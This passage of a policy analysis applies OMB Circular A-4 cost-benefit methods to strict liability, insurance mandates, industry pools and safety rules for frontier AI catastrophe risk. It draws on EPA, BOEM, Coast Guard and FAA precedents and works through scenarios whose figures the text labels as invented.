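EPA and BOEM called for similar amounts of financial assurance but classified its cost differently. The figures use a 7 percent discount rate and are in dollars of different years.

| | EPA's preferred option for mines | BOEM's 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cover demanded | $7.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Premiums and similar costs per year | $171 million | $559 million |
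| Share counted as a cost to society | 26 percent | 100 percent |
| Protection of taxpayers | Transfer of $527 million in total | Unquantified benefit |
| Safer conduct | Unquantified benefit | Not valued |

The Circular's rule on transfers explains why protecting taxpayers adds nothing to net benefits, but not why EPA counted 26 percent of industry's costs as a cost to society while BOEM counted 100 percent. BOEM counted too much, because it included the part of premiums that covers expected claims. EPA probably counted too little, because it treated the cost of capital as a transfer. If BOEM had applied EPA's 26 percent, it would have estimated its rule's cost to society at about $145 million a year instead of $559 million.

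For AI, this choice could determine whether a mandate's benefits exceed its costs. In the earlier example of five developers sharing a $20 billion pool, each would pay up to $320 million a year for capital, plus $20 million for expected claims. The safety measure is worth $300 million a year after its own cost. Under BOEM's method, the mandate would cost $340 million per developer, which exceeds the benefit even if every developer adopted the measure. With EPA's 26 percent, the mandate would cost $88 million and break even if the chance of adoption were about 30 percent. The Circular's wording excludes the $20 million and leaves the analyst to work out how much of the $320 million pays for capital that has other uses.

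When agencies cannot estimate the benefit of safer conduct, the Circular recommends a break-even analysis rather than leaving the benefit out, but neither agency's summary includes one. Agencies can easily count premiums because insurers and bond companies quote prices, whereas estimating safer conduct requires evidence of what companies would have done without the rule. Such evidence is scarce, though BOEM had some in Boomhower's study of Texas drillers, published five years before the 2024 rule. Offshore companies differ from small Texas drillers, so BOEM could not simply have copied his percentages, but it could have used them to judge whether the rule would plausibly improve conduct enough to justify the premiums.

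An agency also has less to decide when Congress has already chosen the remedy. The Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021) extended the requirement to prove ability to pay for oil spills to tank vessels between 100 and 300 gross tons. A 2010 law required this extension, so the Coast Guard could not substitute another remedy. For a shipowner that already carried enough insurance, such a rule adds paperwork but no new premium, because the existing policy is part of the baseline. Frontier developers have almost no catastrophe coverage, so nearly the whole cost of an AI insurance mandate would be new.

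### Nearly certain costs and rare disasters

Both analyses deal mainly with cleanup, which limits how much they apply to AI. Suppose a platform will cost $10 million to dismantle and its owner has a 1 in 10 chance of going bankrupt first (invented figures). A bond shifts an expected $1 million of that cost from taxpayers or previous owners to the present owner. The platform has to be dismantled with or without the bond, so the bond prevents little except delay, and an analysis can fairly call its effect mostly a transfer.

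In the AI example, by contrast, the catastrophe probably never happens, and the case for insurance depends on making it less likely. The analysis of platforms had a modest gap because it didn't quantify safer conduct, but the same omission in an analysis of AI insurance would remove almost the entire case for the mandate.

Mines fall somewhere between the two. They always produce waste, but careful operators can prevent some of it from escaping. EPA's proposal would have rewarded specific precautions that engineers understood by reducing the required coverage for mines with enforceable cleanup plans. An agency regulating AI would need a comparable list of precautions before it could offer developers the same reduction.

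The evidence is also much better for cleanup than for AI catastrophe. BOEM's estimates draw on what companies report spending on dismantling. By its estimates, about $35 billion has a 50 percent chance of covering all routine offshore dismantling, and about $41 billion has a 70 percent chance. By contrast, the estimates of the two groups of AI experts in the earlier example differed by a factor of 100. EPA could estimate defaults from Census records of firms that had closed, but no such records exist for frontier developers after a catastrophe.

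The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a method for rarer events to set insurance requirements for rocket launches. Under part 440 of its commercial space regulations, a launch company must cover the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss that the FAA thinks could reasonably result from the launch. For injuries and damage to the general public, this includes any loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. For government property and personnel involved in the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. To apply these thresholds, the FAA considers how a rocket might fail, where the debris would land, and whom and what it would hit.

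With a threshold, an agency can avoid settling some disagreements about probability. The two groups of AI experts disagree widely, but both put the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe far above 1 in 10 million, so a threshold at that level would require at least $1 trillion of cover under either group's estimates. The required amount would still depend on the worst scenario that the agency thought more likely than 1 in 10 million, and nobody can calculate how an engineered epidemic would spread the way engineers calculate how debris would fall.

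Congress also capped the launch insurance requirement at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for government property, or less if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. Under the same $500 million cap, an AI developer would have to insure only 0.05 percent of the trillion-dollar loss. Even if the insurer cut the premium by the full drop in expected claims, the policy would add only $250,000 a year to the developer's saving from the $200 million safety measure.

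## A worked comparison of the options

No published analysis appears to apply Circular A-4 to liability or compulsory insurance for frontier AI. In his article on regulation by insurance, Trout asks more narrowly whether insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone. He leaves aside the value of spreading risk and writes that he cannot compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct supervision. Weil and Arnold told the California study group that liability can be a cost-effective way to reduce risk. Analysts can test that claim using the Circular's method.

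The comparison below is therefore constructed from the Circular's text and has no official standing. Its figures are invented, except those attributed to a named source.

### The inputs

This comparison uses the developer from the shared example, which has $100 billion in reachable assets and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer has declined a $200 million safety measure that would halve that chance. The comparison also needs the cost of running each option.

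| Further input (invented) | Yearly cost per developer |
|---|---|
| Government supervision of a safety rule | $20 million |
| Extra legal costs under strict liability | $10 million |
| Legal costs if courts also award punitive damages | $30 million |
| Loading and underwriting on a $20 billion policy | $60 million |
| Administration and inspections by an industry pool | $40 million |

The comparison assumes that victims have an even chance of winning under existing negligence law and always win under strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) would consider even odds too high for existing law, since it calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory. Lower odds under negligence law would increase the amount that strict liability transfers to victims, but would not lead the developer to buy the measure.

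The insurance and pool options presuppose strict liability, but their costs leave out the $10 million that it adds.

Better evidence could replace some of these inputs. The federal terrorism insurance program describes hypothetical attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that wrecks a port, and asks insurers to estimate the losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI. The exercise could give an agency a defensible figure for the size of the harm, but the agency would still need another source for its probability.

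### The scores

The columns resemble the accounting statement that OMB (2003) gave agencies guidance on. Every amount is a yearly figure for one developer, measured against a baseline of existing tort law. Real costs include the $200 million measure under each option where the developer adopts it.

| Option | Real costs | Transfers | Risk reduction | Break-even value | Unquantified effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
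| Safety rule | $220 million | None | $500 million | Yearly chance of 1 in 2,270 | Developers may stop looking for better measures |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $50 million more to victims | None | 1% cut in the chance | More care over smaller accidents, some useful research dropped |
| $20 billion insurance mandate | $60 million | $20 million in claims | None from the premium alone | 6% cut in the chance | Inspections, relief from risk for victims |
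| Punitive damages | $230 million | $450 million | $500 million if courts enforce them | Yearly chance of 1 in 2,170 | Disputes over the forecast, no effect without warning accidents |
| Industry pool with $400 billion exposure | $240 million | $200 million in claims | $500 million, but only just | Yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | Mutual monitoring, possible collusion |
| Safety rule with $20 billion insurance | $280 million | $10 million in claims | $500 million | Yearly chance of 1 in 1,790 | Those of both options |

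The measure prevents $500 million of expected harm for $200 million, so its adoption is worth $300 million a year. If *a* is the chance that an option leads the developer to adopt it, the option's net benefit is

*a* × $300 million − the cost of running the option.

For the safety rule, *a* is 1 and the running cost is $20 million, which gives a score of $280 million. The rule breaks even where 0.5 × *p* × $1 trillion = $220 million, or at a yearly chance *p* of about 1 in 2,270. Both figures assume the agency has found a measure that works. If the measure might do nothing, it needs at least a 44 percent chance of working for the rule to break even. Starting from a known measure with a known effect favors the rule, because a regulator's main weakness is that it may not know what to require.

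Strict liability alone loses $10 million, because the developer still declines the measure and *a* is zero. It would do better with a cheaper precaution, such as one that halved the chance for $40 million a year. Under existing law, with even odds of losing in court, this precaution would save the developer only $25 million in expected liability, so the developer would decline it. Under strict liability it would save $50 million, so the developer would adopt it. The net benefit would then be $450 million, much more than the rule achieves with the expensive measure. Among precautions that halve the chance, strict liability alone therefore changes the developer's decision only for those that cost between $25 million and $50 million a year, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

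The insurance mandate requires a $20 billion policy regardless of the developer's assets. The $20 million in expected claims is a transfer, but the $60 million of loading and underwriting is a real cost. That cost equals 6 percent of the $1 billion in expected harm, so the mandate must lower the chance of catastrophe by 6 percent to break even. With the legal costs of strict liability included, the break-even reduction is 7 percent. Both percentages assume that the extra care is free. If the extra care is instead the $200 million measure, the mandate breaks even if there is a 20 percent chance that the insurer gets the developer to adopt it.

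The premium alone is unlikely to achieve either, because the policy raises the developer's annual saving from the measure only from $50 million to $60 million. The policy therefore changes the developer's decision only for precautions that halve the chance and cost between those two amounts a year. For the policy to do more, the insurer would have to make precautions a condition of cover.

The $60 million cost is also a favorable assumption, since the earlier estimate for a $20 billion pool shared by five developers was $80 million to $320 million per developer for capital alone. At those costs, the break-even reduction is 8 to 32 percent.

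Punitive damages work almost as well as the rule if courts enforce the $90 billion award described earlier. If courts would otherwise award nine times the loss, the developer adopts the measure once it puts the chance of full enforcement above about 25 percent. If they would otherwise award an amount equal to the loss, the threshold is about 31 percent. Below these thresholds, the scheme costs $30 million in lawsuits and adds no safety. The table also leaves out the $5 million a year that the measure saves by preventing smaller accidents, because a safety rule would prevent them too.

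In the industry pool, five developers each pledge to pay up to $80 billion after one member's accident, for a total of $400 billion. The pool charges each member for the claims its own conduct is likely to cause. For the developer, this charge is $400 million a year without the safety measure and $200 million with it. The saving exactly equals what the measure costs, and the developer is assumed in the table to adopt it.

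A small drop in what each member can pay would reverse this result. An AI catastrophe could frighten customers away from every developer at once, and if each member could then pay only $70 billion, the measure would save $175 million and the developer would decline it. Holding the money in advance would be more reliable but far too expensive. To raise $300 billion from investors at an extra return of 2 percent, the pool would pay $6 billion a year, or $1.2 billion per member, four times what the measure is worth after its own cost. Monitoring might help, since members with so much at stake would have reason to watch one another, as Friedman argued in Lawfare.

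Adding insurance to the safety rule lowers the net benefit from $280 million to $220 million, because the rule already ensures that the safety measure is taken and insurance adds $60 million in costs. Insurance would have to provide some further benefit to be worth adding.

### What changes the ranking

The next table changes one input at a time. It keeps the running costs fixed, though legal costs would fall if catastrophes were rarer. It also assumes that the developer shares the agency's probability estimate, that courts enforce punitive damages in full, and that the pool's members can pay.

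| Net benefit, $ million a year (invented) | Safety rule | Strict liability | Insurance mandate | Punitive damages | Industry pool | Rule with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared example | 280 | −10 | −60 | 270 | 260 | 220 |
| Assets of $500 billion | 280 | 290 | 240 | 270 | 260 | 220 |
| Yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 | −170 | −10 | −60 | −30 | −40 | −230 |
| Yearly chance of 1 in 200 | 2,280 | 2,290 | 2,240 | 2,270 | 2,260 | 2,220 |
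| Harm of $5 trillion | 2,280 | −10 | −60 | 2,270 | 2,260 | 2,220 |
| Insurer requires the measure | 280 | −10 | 240 | 270 | 260 | 220 |

Differences of $10 million or $20 million mean little because they reflect guesses about running costs. The large differences come from whether the developer adopts the measure.

A developer with assets of $500 billion, above the $400 billion threshold found earlier, adopts the safety measure under strict liability. No rule is then needed, and strict liability ranks first by a trivial margin. The insurance mandate also scores well in that row, but only because strict liability accompanies it, since the insurance itself adds cost and no benefit.

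Expected harm alone doesn't show how strongly strict liability motivates a developer to prevent a catastrophe, because the probability and size of the harm affect that motive differently. Raising the annual probability to 1 in 200 (about the average of the two expert estimates used earlier) or raising the harm to $5 trillion would each bring expected harm to $5 billion a year. The higher probability strengthens the motive because the developer is more likely to lose its $100 billion, while the larger harm leaves it unchanged because the developer still loses only $100 billion.

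The 1-in-200 row also depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. If the true chance were 1 in 200 but the developer thought it was 1 in 1,000, strict liability would again cost $10 million and add no safety, while the rule would still be worth $2.28 billion a year.

The more worried group of experts puts the chance at 1 in 100. At that level, the measure would save the developer $250 million a year even under existing law. A developer that agreed with these experts would already have adopted it, so a rule requiring it would add $20 million in supervision costs and no benefit. The rule would therefore look least useful in the most dangerous case. But a developer that has not adopted the measure at that level of danger presumably does not believe the estimate, and an agency that accepts the estimate has a strong case for the rule.

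At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the measure isn't worth buying, and every option loses money. The rule loses $170 million a year because the developer must buy the measure anyway. Strict liability loses at most $10 million. This supports Weil's claim that people who doubt the danger should find liability cheap. Compulsory insurance lacks this advantage because the developer must pay the loading every year whether or not the danger is real.

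If the insurer makes the measure a condition of cover and enforces it, the mandate is worth $240 million, still $40 million less than the rule. The mandate would be worth more than the rule if government supervision secured the measure less than about 87 percent of the time, or if the insurer found an equally effective measure that cost less than $160 million. The record of cyber insurers is reason for caution about both, but these are the ways an insurer could plausibly do better than a regulator.

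### How much of the loading is a real cost

Part of the loading may be profit above a normal return on capital, which is a transfer from the developer to the insurer's owners. If $15 million of the $60 million is such profit, the real cost is $45 million and the mandate breaks even at a 4.5 percent reduction. This profit could be a larger share of the loading if one insurer covers the whole industry.

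The agencies' past methods would assign very different costs to the same $80 million premium. BOEM's method counts the whole premium as a cost, so the mandate must cut the chance by 8 percent to break even. If only 26 percent is counted, the share EPA counted for mines, the cost is about $21 million and the break-even reduction is about 2 percent. An agency could avoid much of this disagreement by asking insurers to divide their quoted premiums into expected claims, administration, capital and profit.

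### The value of spreading risk

The main table assigns no value to relief from risk, following the Circular's usual assumption of risk-neutrality. The omitted value is large enough to reverse the mandate's score.

Suppose each household in the path of the catastrophe owns $200,000 and would lose $180,000 of it. The developer's own assets would repay a tenth of the loss, or $18,000, which leaves the household with $38,000. The $20 billion policy would pay another $3,600. If well-being depends on the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, and *q* is a small chance of being a victim, the household would pay up to about

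*q* × $200,000 × ln(41,600 / 38,000) = *q* × $18,100

for the policy's protection. The expected payment is only *q* × $3,600. The protection is worth about five times the expected claims because the money arrives when the household has little else.

Across all victims, the $20 million in expected claims would then be worth about $100 million. The extra $80 million exceeds the $60 million of loading, so the mandate would show a gain of about $20 million a year without making anyone more careful.

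An agency should not put this figure in its main table without much more evidence. Some victims would have other insurance or receive public aid, which would make the payment less valuable to them. Much of the harm might be deaths, and money can support the families but cannot make up for the loss to those who died. But for a loss that could ruin many households, an agency could easily give the explanation that the Circular requires for departing from risk neutrality. Showing the result with and without risk aversion on a separate line would be better than leaving risk aversion out.

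Trout ignores this effect, which is defensible because he is concerned with firms, and he takes them to be roughly risk-neutral. But the gain here goes to victims.

### Victims abroad and late payments

If half the harm falls outside the United States, the rule's net benefit drops from $280 million to $30 million. The rule's costs exceed its benefits if less than 44 percent of the harm is domestic. For the insurance mandate, the domestic harm that care could prevent is only $500 million, and the $10 million in expected claims paid to foreign victims counts as a cost, which brings the total cost to $70 million. The mandate must then cut the chance of a catastrophe by 14 percent to break even. A table of worldwide effects beside the domestic one would show readers that neither measure had become less effective.

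Delays weaken liability more than they weaken the rule. Suppose courts take ten years to distribute the developer's money. A dollar due in ten years is worth 74 cents now at the Circular's 3 percent rate and 51 cents at 7 percent. A developer using those rates would value the pool's $200 million saving at $149 million or $102 million and decline the measure. The saving would match the cost only if the developer's exposure were $538 billion or $787 billion, instead of $400 billion without the delay. A real developer would use its own cost of capital, which is probably nearer the higher rate.

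The rule also has a timing problem if money spent this year prevents harm much later. At a 7 percent discount rate, the $500 million benefit is worth less than the $220 million cost if the harm is more than about 12 years away. At 3 percent, the threshold is about 28 years. An agency can't avoid choosing between these rates by using the ones that OMB updates every year for leases and similar federal decisions. Those rates do not apply to regulatory analysis, according to OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*.

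### What a backstop costs taxpayers

The main table omits a government backstop because its largest effect is a transfer. Under the layered design described earlier, the government's expected payments to victims would be about $980 million a year. At OMB's rate of 25 cents per dollar of revenue, raising that money through taxes would cost the economy another $245 million a year, more than the total cost of the safety rule.

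OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* covers this "excess burden" in guidance on public investment, which is separate from OMB's guidance on regulatory analysis, so an agency would have to explain why it used the figure. The added burden would be smaller if Congress would have helped victims anyway. For example, if Congress would have paid half the money as disaster relief, only about $122 million of the burden would be new.

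A backstop can also make developers less careful. For example, a precaution might cost $4 million a year and lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percent. Under existing law, it would save the developer $5 million, so the developer would take it. If the backstop left only $4.5 billion of the loss with the developer and its insurer, the precaution would save them $450,000, and the developer would drop it. Society would save the $4 million but lose roughly $100 million in safety.

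### When nobody survives to collect

If the measure also lowered the chance of human extinction, the benefit in the rule's row would rise greatly. The developer's savings under strict liability, the insurance mandate and the pool would not change, because those savings depend on what victims could collect.

An agency should therefore score extinction separately from catastrophes that leave victims able to sue. A single average would credit liability with preventing extinction, even though no one would be left to sue.

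### The accounts for deregulation

Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to offset the cost of new regulations, so the options also need a second comparison that leaves out safety benefits. Under OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), a regulation needs no offset if it only moves money between taxpayers and the beneficiaries of a program. A new fee or penalty that adds no net cost is also exempt.

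Under this guidance, an agency that imposed the safety rule would need to find about $220 million a year in offsetting savings. The insurance mandate would require about $60 million, since its expected claims are a transfer. A risk-based fee, if Congress authorized one, might require almost none. The amount for the backstop is less certain, because OMB warns that transfers that "induce moral hazard or other inefficient behavior" may need an offset. The mandate would therefore be much easier to issue than the rule, even though the main table shows a net loss of $60 million a year for the mandate and a net gain of $280 million for the rule.

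The national security exception is narrow. The analysis must show that improving national or homeland security is the regulation's main direct benefit. For a binding rule, the agency and OIRA must also agree that the rule qualifies for the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip the usual public notice and comment. The national security exception would therefore suit an emergency rule better than a licensing or insurance program that takes years to design.

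A rule's timing also affects its recorded cost. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* converts costs to 2024 values at 7 percent a year, so a continuing cost of $200 million first imposed in 2025 appears as $187 million. By the same method, a $220 million rule that took effect in 2028 would appear as about $168 million. Waiting makes the rule look cheaper without reducing what developers spend, and the accounts leave out the harm expected during the delay.

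These accounts do not replace the ordinary analysis. OMB says that agencies must still weigh benefits against costs under Executive Order 12866.

### Substitutes for a rule or additions to it

The Circular lists liability and insurance as alternatives, but a safety rule usually leaves tort law in force, and an insurance requirement can accompany it. Comparing each option separately with the rule is the right way to test the claim that liability makes a rule unnecessary. When a regulation has several parts that affect one another, though, the Circular's guidance is to calculate the net benefits with and without each part.

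This calculation depends on which option the agency counts first, so reporting only one order could make either look useless. Suppose the insurer would make the safety measure a condition of coverage. The rule alone is worth $280 million and the mandate alone $240 million, but together they are worth $220 million, because the developer adopts the measure only once. If the agency counts the rule first, adding insurance appears to reduce the total by $60 million, and if it counts insurance first, adding the rule appears to reduce it by $20 million.

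Insurance also has less left to reduce after the rule has halved the risk. It must cut the remaining risk by 12 percent to cover its $60 million cost, compared with 6 percent on its own.

Insurance could still be worth its cost if it improved compliance. If developers adopt the measure 80 percent of the time under government supervision and an insurer's inspections raise this to 100 percent, the improvement is worth $60 million a year, which equals the cost of the policy. Such an improvement might be plausible if the agency had few engineers and the insurer had many, but a developer could hide a breach from both.

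Strict liability may be more valuable beside a rule than on its own. Suppose the developer already spends $8 million a year on another precaution, without which the chance of catastrophe would be a quarter higher. Under existing law, the precaution saves the developer $12.5 million a year in expected damages. The safety rule halves the danger, which cuts that saving to $6.25 million, so the developer drops the precaution. Society then loses $125 million a year in safety and saves $8 million, a net loss of $117 million. Strict liability would double the developer's saving to $12.5 million, and the developer would keep the precaution. After $10 million in legal costs, adding strict liability to the rule produces a net benefit of $107 million a year, although its net benefit alone was −$10 million.

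The opposite can happen if strict liability replaces negligence. In the earlier example from Kolstad and colleagues, the fear of being found negligent made a basic rule more effective, and strict liability would remove that fear. The agency would therefore have to compare the rule with each liability standard separately.

An agency should evaluate liability and insurance mainly as additions to a safety rule, but it should also report how each scores as a substitute for the rule, because Congress might pass only one of these options.

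Adopting one option can also change the chance of adopting another. Trout discusses the worry that insurance could crowd out advance regulation. If an insurance mandate made a later safety rule 10 percentage points less likely, the expected loss would be $28 million a year, on top of the mandate's own cost. Insurers might instead lobby for the rule, since they would pay part of the damages from a catastrophe. Trout counts lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce harm.
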